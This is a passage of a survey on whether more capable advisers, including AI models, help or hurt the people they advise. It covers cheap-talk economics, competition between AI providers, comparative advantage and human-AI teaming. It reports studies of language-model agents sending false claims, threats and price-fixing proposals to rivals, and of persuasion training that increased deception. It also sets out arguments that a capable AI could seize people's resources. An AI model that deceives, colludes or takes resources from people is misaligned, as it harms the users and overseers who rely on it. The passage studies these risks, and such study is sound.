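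The result reverses if errors follow a normal distribution. The most extreme of many normal errors is fairly predictable, so the listener can subtract most of it. An expert with nine facts then gives more useful advice than the friend with two, however much the expert's preferences differ from the listener's. More facts also help if the adviser can commit in advance to a rule for choosing among them, as a newspaper with a reputation to protect might. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the rule that is best for the adviser is also best for the listener, however much their preferences differ.

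An adviser may also withhold its evidence. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) models a political leader who wants policy to fit the facts and an agency that prefers policy to stay close to the status quo. The agency can reveal or withhold its evidence, and it earns a reward for revealing it. The leader changes policy more in response to evidence from a more competent agency, so a more competent agency has more to lose by revealing it.

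In a simplified case with invented numbers, the agency wants no change in policy, and its loss is the square of any change. It gets a reward worth 2 for sharing evidence. Evidence from a mediocre agency would move policy by 1, so that agency gains 2 − 1 = 1 by sharing it. The same evidence from an excellent agency would move policy by 2, so that agency would get 2 − 4 = −2 by sharing and stays silent. The leader can't infer anything from the silence, because the hidden evidence could point in either direction, so he would be better off with the mediocre agency.

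One remedy is to make disclosure compulsory. Denisenko and colleagues find that this works if the agency already has the information, and works best if the agency is competent. But if the agency can choose whether to investigate, a competent one may stop investigating, so the leader should demand disclosure only from relatively incompetent agencies. Pei (2015), however, in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, adds a cost of learning to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that the adviser passes on everything she gathers, because she has no reason to gather detail that nobody would believe.

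### Knowledge about something both sides care about

Learning about a second option can make a biased adviser more useful. Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in *Lecture 4*, his MIT course notes on cheap talk. A seller has two goods and earns the same from either, and a buyer wants at most one. Each good is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer. Buying nothing is also worth between 0 and 1 to her, and only she knows that value.

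If the seller knew the value of only one good, he would always praise it and the buyer would ignore him. If he knows both values, he can credibly tell her which good is better, since he doesn't mind which she buys. The better good is worth ⅔ on average, compared with ½ for one picked blindly, so the chance of a sale rises from ½ to ⅔. Her average payoff rises from 0.63 to 0.72. The seller still wants a sale more than she does, but his extra knowledge helps with a choice on which their interests don't conflict. However, Wolitzky notes that small private preferences could upset equilibria like this one. A seller who secretly wanted to clear his stock of one good would recommend that one.

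In these models, more knowledge can make an adviser more or less useful. It helps when it reduces his errors without changing what he wants, or when it concerns a choice on which he and the listener agree. It can hurt when it shows him where his interests differ from the listener's, gives him more extreme facts to choose from, or makes his evidence so persuasive that he would rather hide it. Green, in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, also finds for the general problem that better information may be harmful, though he gives a condition under which it is beneficial. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, surveys ways to get more from a biased expert, including repeated dealings in which the listener can later check what he said, and the use of several experts.

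### Language models that trade with one another

These results concern people who reason perfectly about each other's motives. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies what language models write to agents with competing interests. In its simulation, several models, typically four, each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. Each starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and is scored on its own profit. The agents can email one another privately and trade goods or money. They are told to run a profitable business, with no mention of honesty or deception.

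Twenty runs with 13 models produced 2,583 emails between agents. A language model classified each email, code compared its factual claims with the simulator's records, and a second language-model check looked for deceptive intent in summaries of the sender's reasoning. Li and colleagues counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to fix prices or otherwise collude against customers. By this measure, 12.6% of emails were misaligned. About 65% of these were false claims, and about 21% were collusion, which need not mislead the recipient.

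They measured capability by ranking 12 of the models by how much profit each made when it ran the business alone. This rank had almost no correlation with the share of misaligned emails (−0.07). Stronger models also didn't send more misaligned emails to weaker ones. A larger gap in rank between sender and recipient multiplied the odds of a misaligned email by 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Circumstances made more difference, with the odds 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent the agent a misaligned email and 1.58 times as high when the agent was short of stock. The association with low stock weakened when other models classified the emails.

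The result is evidence against the simple prediction that a more capable agent will use its advantage to mislead weaker ones, but it is not strong evidence that the capability gap has no effect. With a different model as judge, the 95% interval for the effect ran from 0.58 to 2.52, so it could be substantial in either direction. The classifier also missed many cases. Its first stage caught only 57% of the emails that one of the researchers had flagged in a set of 50. The models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, are no longer the strongest available.

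Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The main judge found no confirmed intent to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails for which it had the sender's reasoning, though it saw that reasoning only in summary. All 137 false claims about payments came from agents that had already looked at their bank records, in 73% of cases within the previous simulated day. These errors therefore did not come from a lack of access to information.

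The study measured what agents sent, but not whether recipients believed it or lost money by it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the client is never systematically fooled, but the adviser tells her so little that she loses three times as much as she would by letting him decide. Counting false messages would not detect that loss. The study's traders were also rivals with no duty to advise one another, and their capability was skill at running a business rather than knowledge that the recipient lacked. To find out whether a better-informed model gives more useful advice, researchers would have to vary what the model knows, hold its incentives fixed, and score the listener's decisions.

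## Can competition or trade turn self-interested capability into help?

A biased adviser has reason to withhold some of what he knows from his client. If she can consult several advisers with different biases, one of them may gain by telling her what another would hide. Self-interested helpers may also benefit her by trading with her. Either way, she would get help without anyone changing the helpers' goals.

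### Advisers whose biases cancel

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can consult several AI models, each from a provider with its own goals. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond to anything the user writes. She sees these rules, talks to the models and chooses an action. Everyone's payoff depends on her action and on facts about which the models have more information than she does. The providers are in a Nash equilibrium when none could do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs.

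The main assumption is that her utility function lies close to the *convex hull* of the providers' utility functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This means that some weighted average, after adding or subtracting a constant, must be within a small error ε of her utility for every action and every state of the world. No provider has to share her goals, and she doesn't have to know the weights.

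In the paper's example, a doctor consults models from drug companies that want patients to get well but also want to sell their own drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of her patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one is worth 4. Each company values the patient's benefit in full and gets a bonus of 8 when the doctor prescribes its drug.

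| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Worth to patient | Worth to company A | Worth to company B | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| A | B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B | A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Each company wants every patient to take its own drug. But every prescription pays only one bonus, so the companies' average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 4. If the doctor cares only about her patients, the condition holds exactly.

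Now suppose neither model tells her anything, and she prescribes A to everyone out of habit. The average payoff is 7 for patients, 15 for company A and 7 for company B. If company A were the only provider, it would stay silent, because a truthful model would bring it only 14. But company B can raise its payoff from 7 to 14 by deploying a truthful model, so silence is not an equilibrium. Nor is any other arrangement that leaves patients worse off than truthful advice would, because the average of the two companies' payoffs is then also lower, and at least one of them would gain by deploying a truthful model.

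### What the theorems guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the simplest, they assume that the user makes the best possible use of all the models, and that a perfectly aligned model could have taught her the best action given all the information she and the models have. Her utility in every Nash equilibrium is then at most 2ε lower than it would be with the aligned model. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

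Even an aligned model could often tell her only roughly how good each action is. The theorem for this case requires her to report her beliefs honestly in every round and to choose at random, with better actions more likely. Her information and the models' must also be substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable. She then does nearly as well as if she knew everything the models know, with small further losses from her estimation errors and random choices.

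The remaining theorem needs no assumption about what she could learn. She evaluates every model in advance and then uses only the one that serves her best, as a hospital might when it tests several models and contracts with one provider. She again gets at least what an aligned model would give her, minus 2ε.

Consulting several advisers is not enough if they ignore one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge tries a defendant who is guilty with probability ⅔. A correct verdict is worth 2 to her and a wrong one is worth 1. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if she convicts, the defence lawyer gets the same payoff as the judge if she acquits, and each gets nothing otherwise, so their utilities add up to hers.

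Each lawyer plans as if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts when she has no information. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Half of the defendants called innocent are then innocent, which is just enough for a judge who acquits when the odds are even. She averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer. Perfect information would give her 2. If the lawyers took each other into account, this would not be an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could raise his payoff from ⅔ to 4/3 by telling the truth. By the first theorem, the judge would then get 2 in every equilibrium.

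### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI judgements can match a person better than any single AI does. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and used these scores as the user's utility. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rephrased prompts, which stood for 100 imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. For films, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was about 71%. A plain average did worse than the best single provider on films, so the weights matter.

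They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion polls. The best weighted combination of the models, with no negative weights, consistently matched people better than the best single model did.

These experiments support the idea that different errors can cancel. They are weaker evidence about conflicting interests, because most of the simulated providers were trying to match the user or a typical film viewer. (Results were similar with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and an action-film fan.) The experiments also measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error for any action in any state.

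Random errors also cancel slowly as providers are added. If each provider aims at the user's utility with independent errors, then by the paper's formula 415 providers are enough to make ε at most 0.1 with 95% probability in a task with ten actions and ten states. Real markets have far fewer leading providers, and those that use similar data and methods probably share some errors, which averaging does not remove.

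Collina and colleagues then computed equilibria for markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider helped her significantly. The simulated providers calculated their best responses, so the results test the theory but not how companies behave.

### Many users and one market

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users with different goals. Whether competition helps them depends on whether a provider can offer each user a different model or must offer everyone the same one.

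In a version of the paper's example, two users, Ann and Ben, must each identify which of 20 equally likely states is true. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and giving no answer 0.1. Two providers know the state. One gets ¼ if Ann answers correctly and ¾ if Ben gives no answer. The other gets ¼ if Ben answers correctly and ¾ if Ann gives no answer.

If each provider must offer everyone the same model, both providers can stay silent in equilibrium. Ann and Ben then give no answer and get 0.1 each, and each provider gets ¾. A provider that switched to a truthful model would inform both users and get only ¼.

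When providers can personalise their models, they no longer both stay silent. The provider that wants Ann to answer correctly can tell only her the truth, which raises its payoff from ¾ to 1. The other can do the same for Ben. Both users then learn the truth, and each provider ends up with ¼, less than it got when both were silent.

The general theorem for personalised models has two conditions. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. If both hold, every user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned provider that knows only what all the relevant providers know. New users with unusual preferences don't weaken this guarantee for existing users, but they can when everyone must get the same model. The guarantee for a shared model also requires a stronger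 condition, that each relevant provider's utility be close to a weighted sum of the users' own utilities. On opinion-poll data, the error in meeting this stronger condition was about 30–40% larger.

Personalisation helps here only because providers compete. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single provider can use private messages to exploit each user separately.

### Where competition can fail

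The theorems require providers to commit to how their models will behave. This is reasonable for a model with fixed weights, but Collina and colleagues note that cheap talk, where providers make no such commitment, may describe future agents better if their behaviour changes over time. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, so no guarantee could then cover every equilibrium.

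Providers must also not collude, because in a Nash equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several might gain by changing theirs together. In the drug example, suppose company A's bonus is 24 instead of 8. The condition still holds exactly, with a weight of ¼ on company A and ¾ on company B. For each patient who takes drug A but needs B, company A gains 18 and company B loses 14. Company A could pay company B 16 per patient to keep company B's model silent. Each company would then gain 2, and the patient would lose 6. Collusion among AI agents is a realistic concern, since some of the language models that ran rival vending-machine businesses proposed it to one another.

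Another danger is that all the providers share a bias. Drug companies disagree about which drug to prescribe, but they all prefer some drug to none. Suppose a few patients are best off with no drug, which is worth 10 to them, while either drug is worth 7. With the original bonuses, if the doctor gives each drug to half of these patients, each company averages 11 per patient, 7 from the patient's benefit and 4 from the bonus. If a company told her that these patients need no drug, it would get only 10, so neither company has a reason to tell her.

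Finally, the user has to know which model serves her best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, who chose between two messages. The simulated audience saw only the messages and could not check them, so training could reward persuasion but not accuracy. Deception and other harmful content increased in nine out of ten cases. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in one model's social media posts, though it fell in the other's. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original's in 56% of comparisons.

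### Trading with someone better at everything

Trade can also lead a self-interested agent to help. An agent has a *comparative advantage* in a task if it gives up less of something else to do the task than another agent would, even if the other agent does the task faster.

For example, suppose an AI can write 100 reports or prepare 10 lessons with an hour of computing, and a teacher can write 2 reports or prepare 1 lesson in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each lesson it prepares, while she gives up only 2. Both therefore gain if she prepares lessons for the AI in exchange for between 2 and 10 reports each.

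If she works alone for eight hours and divides her time equally, she produces 8 reports and 4 lessons. If she instead prepares 8 lessons and trades 4 of them to the AI for 5 reports each, she has 20 reports and 4 lessons. The AI gives up 20 reports for the 4 lessons, half the 40 it would have given up by preparing them itself.

Making the AI ten times faster at both tasks would not change this range of exchange rates, because it would still give up 10 reports for each lesson it prepared. But if it improved only at lessons and could prepare 50 an hour, it would give up 2 reports per lesson, the same as she does, and neither would gain from trade.

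*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Smith (2024), uses comparative advantage to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI does everything better, because the total amount of AI is limited. When Smith reposted the piece two years later, he stressed that he had called this possible, not certain.

### Why gains from trade may not be enough to live on

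Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not any particular wage. The AI can prepare a lesson with six minutes of computing, and nobody will pay the teacher more for one than that computing costs. If an hour of computing costs $500, she can earn up to $50 an hour. If it costs $5, she can earn at most 50 cents. An Econlib article describes a model by the economist Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate human skills. Smith's hopeful case therefore depends on computing staying scarce.

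*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) warns that wages could fall too low to live on, but notes that most economists are more optimistic because past automation created at least as many opportunities as it destroyed.

People and computers may also need the same scarce inputs. At 50 cents an hour, the teacher earns about $1,000 a year. If a data centre will pay $3,000 a year for the land that grows her food, she can't outbid it, even though both sides still gain from every lesson she sells. Smith accepts a similar exception, noting that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

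A much stronger party may also prefer taking to trading. The theorem compares trade with leaving each other alone, but the AI may also be able to seize the teacher's resources. Trading with her gains it 20 reports a day, but if her land and electricity could support one more hour of computing a day, seizing them would gain it 100. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post, quotes Yudkowsky's point that the law of comparative advantage didn't prevent horses from being sent to the glue factory once cars arrived, or Native Americans from losing their land.

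People also wouldn't be safe just because sparing them took few resources. A superintelligence that captured the Sun's output would give up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy by leaving Earth its sunlight, according to Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. For the billionaire Bernard Arnault, a similar share of his wealth is $77, and he doesn't give that to everyone who asks.

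### How long people keep their leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when a bargain with AI leaves people better off than before AI existed. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI produces less without people's cooperation. If it could produce 70% as much without them, an AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 30% of the resources to keep their cooperation. If people need 20% to live as well as before and to keep working, some deal benefits both sides. Once the AI can produce 85% as much alone, it will give up at most 15%, and no such deal exists.

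In this model, the deal ends because the AI grows more independent, not merely because it becomes more productive. Even before the deal ends, an AI with strong bargaining power can leave people with only what they would have if talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI.

Competition between AIs can raise people's share, but never above the 30% or 15% that their cooperation is worth. Copies of one model might bargain as a single party instead of competing. People who can replace one another, meanwhile, undercut each other's price. The benefits of leverage therefore go to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips, and not necessarily to everyone else.

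People could also gain leverage by being able to impose losses on the AI. If the AI that is 85% independent would lose 10% of its maximum output when talks broke down, it would give up as much as 25% of the resources. But a loss of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows.

One reply is that growth reduces the share of resources needed to support people. In Mohseni's formula, people need 20% of the resources if AI lets them get five times as much from those resources, but only 5% if it lets them get twenty times as much. At 5%, a deal with the AI that is 85% independent becomes possible again. Mohseni accepts this, but answers that an uncaring AI that needs nothing from people has no reason to leave them even 5%.

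The AI may never become fully independent of people. New tasks for people may keep appearing, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that the AI's dependence will fade.

Barnett has also argued that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they have if the AI could get everything it wanted without their resources, but an AI with insatiable goals would want those resources too.

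The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law will protect people's property, so that they can live on the income from it. If the teacher owned the land that the data centre wants, its offer would raise her income from $1,000 a year to $4,000. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein likewise propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides can profit from repeated trade. But someone has to enforce these rights against the stronger party. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose own goals then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument, since these might need nothing from people and risk nothing by disempowering them.

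## Can a better performer be a worse partner?

A helper that wants exactly what the beneficiary wants can still become less useful to her as it gets better at the task. The best singles player in tennis may not be the best doubles partner, because doubles also requires the players to work well together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) make this comparison in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* and argue that developers should train AI systems for the whole team's results, not for accuracy alone.

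### A less accurate model that shows when it is sure

Suppose a doctor can choose between two AI models for reading scans. Model A is right 90% of the time but gives no useful sign of which answers might be wrong. Model B is right 85% of the time, but it marks 60% of its answers as sure, and 99% of those are right, compared with 64% of the rest. The doctor is right 85% of the time, both overall and on the scans where B is unsure.

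With model A, she can't tell which answers to check, so she should accept them all and be right 90% of the time. Reading a random 40% of the scans herself would lower her accuracy to 88%. With model B, she can accept the sure answers and read the other scans herself, which gives 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 85% = 93.4%. This is *complementarity*, where human and AI together do better than either alone.

Model B also makes her do more work. Bansal and colleagues give 1 point for a correct decision, subtract β for a mistake, and subtract λ when she solves a case herself. If her own accuracy is a, she should accept the AI's answer whenever its confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). When β is 1, model A gives her an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and model B gives her 0.868 − 0.4λ. So B is the better teammate only if λ, the penalty for reading a scan herself, is less than 0.17. If β is 9, that limit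 rises to 0.85.

Bansal and colleagues then retrained accurate classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff, using two artificial datasets and four real ones on subjects such as credit risk and hospital deaths. They simulated the human. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the payoff from the team's decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

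The real datasets gave much weaker support. In six of eight combinations of dataset and model, retraining raised the expected payoff, which depends on how confident the classifier is in the right answer. But the payoff from the decisions themselves fell in all eight. An exhaustive search on simplified data found classifiers that made better teammates for two of the four real datasets, though the gains were below 0.01.

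### Why no rule for combining predictions is always safe

Someone who works with model B needs to know how well she does on the scans that B finds hard. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show what can go wrong without this knowledge. They assume that every party's predictions are *calibrated*, so that, for example, 70% of the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance of being positive are positive. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns everyone's probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, for example by averaging them or following whoever is most confident. They call a strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party.

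They prove that every reliable strategy always follows the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain. It may also break ties in a fixed way when the favoured party is at exactly 50%. Any other strategy does worse than every party alone in some situation.

Here is such a situation with 18 patients, built using the method in their proof. The doctor and the AI go with the judgment of whichever of them is more confident.

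| Patients | Truth | AI's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 75% | 33% | Ill (wrong) |
| 6 | Ill | 75% | 100% | Ill |
| 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% | Ill |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 75% | Ill (wrong) |
| 6 | Ill | 100% | 75% | Ill |
| 1 | Ill | 33% | 100% | Ill |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the AI gives eight patients a 75% chance of illness, and six of them are ill. Each party makes three mistakes alone, but together they make four. Averaging their probabilities leads to the same four mistakes.

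A calibrated 75% may no longer be right once we know the other party's estimate. Whenever one party's estimate is 75% and the other's is 33%, the patient is healthy. Someone with past records of both sets of predictions could learn this and get all 18 patients right, but no one could learn it from the probabilities alone.

Complete certainty is an exception because no other information can overturn it. If the doctor decides and the AI overrules her only when it is certain, they make two mistakes instead of three. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a model for collaboration, in which one party is in charge and the other corrects only obvious errors.

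The theorem doesn't contradict the example of model B, because that example assumed something about the pair, namely that the doctor is right on 85% of the scans where B is unsure. If she were instead right on every scan that B is sure about and on only half of the rest, she would be right 80% of the time alone, compared with B's 85%. If they divided the scans as before, they would be right 79.4% of the time, which is worse than either of them alone.

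Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining predictions works. The first is that the parties make their mistakes independently. Three people who are each right 85% of the time would then reach the right answer 94% of the time by majority vote. Nobody can guarantee this independence for a human and an AI, because both may find the same cases hard. The second condition is having data on how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes, which lets a system learn when to trust each party.

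The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. Under squared error, averaging never does worse than the worst party. For the 18 patients, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.09, even though it adds a wrong decision.

Whether people and models make the same mistakes therefore has to be tested. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and model errors must be correlated for the two together to outperform either alone, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models err on different questions from people had limited effect.

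### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also become less accurate by treating an AI's answer as independent confirmation when it is based on facts she has already considered. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a human and an AI that each have some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. They find that a more capable AI can make the human less accurate if she ignores the overlap between their clues.

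Suppose a doctor has 12 equally informative clues and is right 84.1% of the time. An AI that sees just one of the same clues is right 61% of the time. If she adds its evidence to her own at full weight, she counts that clue twice, and by Kong and colleagues' formula her accuracy falls to 83.4%. An AI that sees four of her clues is right 72% of the time, but now she counts four clues twice and her accuracy falls to 82.7%. The better AI is the worse partner, though the difference is small. (If it saw all 12, she would count everything twice, which would leave her decisions as they were.)

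If all four of the AI's clues were new to her, she would be right 87.6% of the time, even though the AI alone would be no more accurate. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack. Trusting the AI less can also protect someone who double-counts clues, but it wastes good evidence when the AI's clues are new.

Automatic methods for combining predictions have a similar weakness. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) studies a method that assumes the human's information is independent of the model's. As the model approaches the best possible predictor, this assumption fails and the combined predictions become more miscalibrated.

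### Agreement and correction

An AI that supplies what a person lacks will often disagree with her, and she may then stop listening to it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, a person follows her own judgment when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases in which it agrees with her.

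Suppose she is confident about half of her cases, and is right on 80% of those and 50% of the rest. An AI that is right on 95% of all cases, with mistakes independent of hers, agrees with her on 77% of the confident ones. She therefore follows it on 77% of her unsure cases. She is then right on 84.7% of the unsure cases and 82.3% of all cases.

Now suppose another AI always agrees with her when she is confident and is right on 95% of the other cases. Its overall accuracy is only 87.5%, and she follows it whenever she is unsure, so she is also right 87.5% of the time. The less accurate AI is the better partner, unless copying her lowers its accuracy on the cases where she is unsure to below 84.7%.

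Amin and colleagues prove that, for a simple type of classifier, this side effect can become severe. As a single model approaches the one that agrees with the person most, each further gain in agreement causes a larger loss of accuracy on the cases where she is unsure. The loss for each such gain grows without limit if the two aims keep conflicting.

The researchers tested the idea on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise with confidence, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the users from people's answers about 500 of the photographs. To leave room for the human to contribute, they stopped training each model when it reached about human accuracy.

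| AI | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of simulated user with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% |
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, one to agree and one to correct | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained to correct was about nine points less accurate than the standard one but a slightly better partner. An AI trained only to agree was worse than no AI. In the last row, the system shows the advice of whichever of its two models is more confident. This system produced the best team result, but users would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

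In this model, agreeing with a confident person does not make the outcome worse, because she would have ignored a correction anyway. But real people sometimes change their minds when an adviser challenges a confident mistake. An AI that always agreed with them in such cases would take away that chance to reconsider.

### Playing chess with a weaker partner

Correct advice can also lead to a position that the person can't handle. Chess players often copy a computer program's move, then fail to find the moves that should follow it. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this problem with teams of one strong and one weak chess program. They call a strong agent *skill-compatible* if a much weaker partner can follow up effectively on its actions.

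The teams played in two formats. In tag team, a coin flip before each move decided whether the strong or the weak partner made it, and the two could not consult. In hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chose a move with a piece of that type.

The weak partner was Maia 1100, a program trained to predict the moves of people rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, around the 20th percentile. The opposing team had another copy of Maia and a superhuman program called Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

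Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner:

- Tree searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it plans for a game in which everyone plays like Maia.
- Expector uses models of all the players. In tag team, it considers the four possible orders in which strong and weak partners might make the next two moves, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might choose with each type of piece.
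- Attuned starts as Leela and trains further on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The scores below count a draw as half a win, so 50% is an even result.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
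| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three new programs beat Leela's team, though they are much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. The bottom row is a control in which the partner is a second Maia. It lost heavily in both formats, so resemblance to Maia alone doesn't explain why a strong partner does well.

To see how the programs won, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's probability of winning. In tag team, Expector's own moves reduced it by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the moves of Expector's weak partner reduced it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. Expector's advantage from its partner's better moves was four times as large as its disadvantage from its own worse ones.

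Part of that difference came from harming the opponents. Expector often chose moves that led the opposing Maia into mistakes. A version that Hamade and colleagues limited to setting such traps still scored 62.5%, while one that only made things easier for its own partner scored 57.0%. Attuned also set traps, but its immediate effect on its partner was not measurably greater than Leela's. For someone whose work involves no weak opponent, 57.0% is therefore a better guide to the value of skill-compatibility than 66.5%.

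Results were also mixed in hand and brain, where Expector was the only program whose choice of piece improved its partner's moves on average. Tree's choices made Maia's moves slightly worse, but it still won more games, partly because its corrections left the opponents in positions where they made bigger mistakes. Letting Maia choose every move, which is the same as always agreeing with it, scored 40%.

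A program that worked well with one partner did not always work well with another. The Expector designed for Maia 1100 fell to 53.0% in tag team and 45.5% in hand and brain when paired with a stronger Maia, trained on players rated 1900. Hamade and colleagues suspect that such programs set traps that better players avoid. Programs designed for the stronger Maia always worked with the weaker one. Expector scored only 44% with a different program that was about as strong as Maia 1100 but had a very different style. Its median score was 53.3% with models of 23 individual human players, though no people played in these experiments.

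### Reasoning that a weaker model can continue

Language models that learn by reinforcement learning can also develop habits that weaker partners find hard to follow. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the model gets no reward for keeping its working readable. In one recent example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in test games in an algebraic shorthand it had invented.

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) adapts the chess method to this problem. A strong "senior" model and a weaker "junior" write each solution together, and a coin flip decides which one writes each word. If the answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write such solutions, while the junior stays fixed. This rewards the senior for writing text that the junior can continue without getting the answer wrong, so nobody has to define in advance what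 makes a solution readable.

They tried this on school maths problems with versions of Llama 2, an older and fairly weak model. The senior had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the junior did not use, and it appeared in 99% of the senior's answers. After 20 training updates, the notation had disappeared. With the same training but no junior, it still appeared in 99% of answers. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to that language within 80 updates.

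The senior's accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33% in those 20 updates, and later fell further. At 33%, it was still above the junior's 24%. The junior may not have caused the decline, because training without a junior also lowered accuracy, from 40% to 34%. The basic method ignored failed solutions, so West and colleagues suspect that the senior learned mainly from easy problems. Learning from failures and giving less weight to the junior's words greatly reduced the decline, and the notation still disappeared.

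A 2026 successor caused almost no loss in solo performance. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on competition maths. The senior and junior began as identical copies, and only the senior was trained, on the words it had written itself. In the test, they took turns writing one reasoning step at a time. The table shows how many problems they solved in at least one of four attempts.

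| Training | Senior alone | Senior and junior taking turns | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Standard, with a weak penalty for differing from the junior | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% |
| Standard, with a strong penalty for differing from the junior | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The tandem senior scored 0.7 points lower alone, a difference well within the margin of error, and 2.3 points higher with its partner. The senior with the strong penalty kept 98% of its score, but largely because its score was lower to begin with, so the last column can mislead when read without the others. Forcing a model to resemble its partner made it weaker, much as a second Maia made a poor partner in chess. Practising with the partner did not weaken the model.

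The tandem senior's reasoning was also easier for the junior to predict. It used more linking phrases such as "This gives", while the standard model used more headings and bold labels. The tandem senior took 9.4 hours to train, compared with 7.8 for the standard model.

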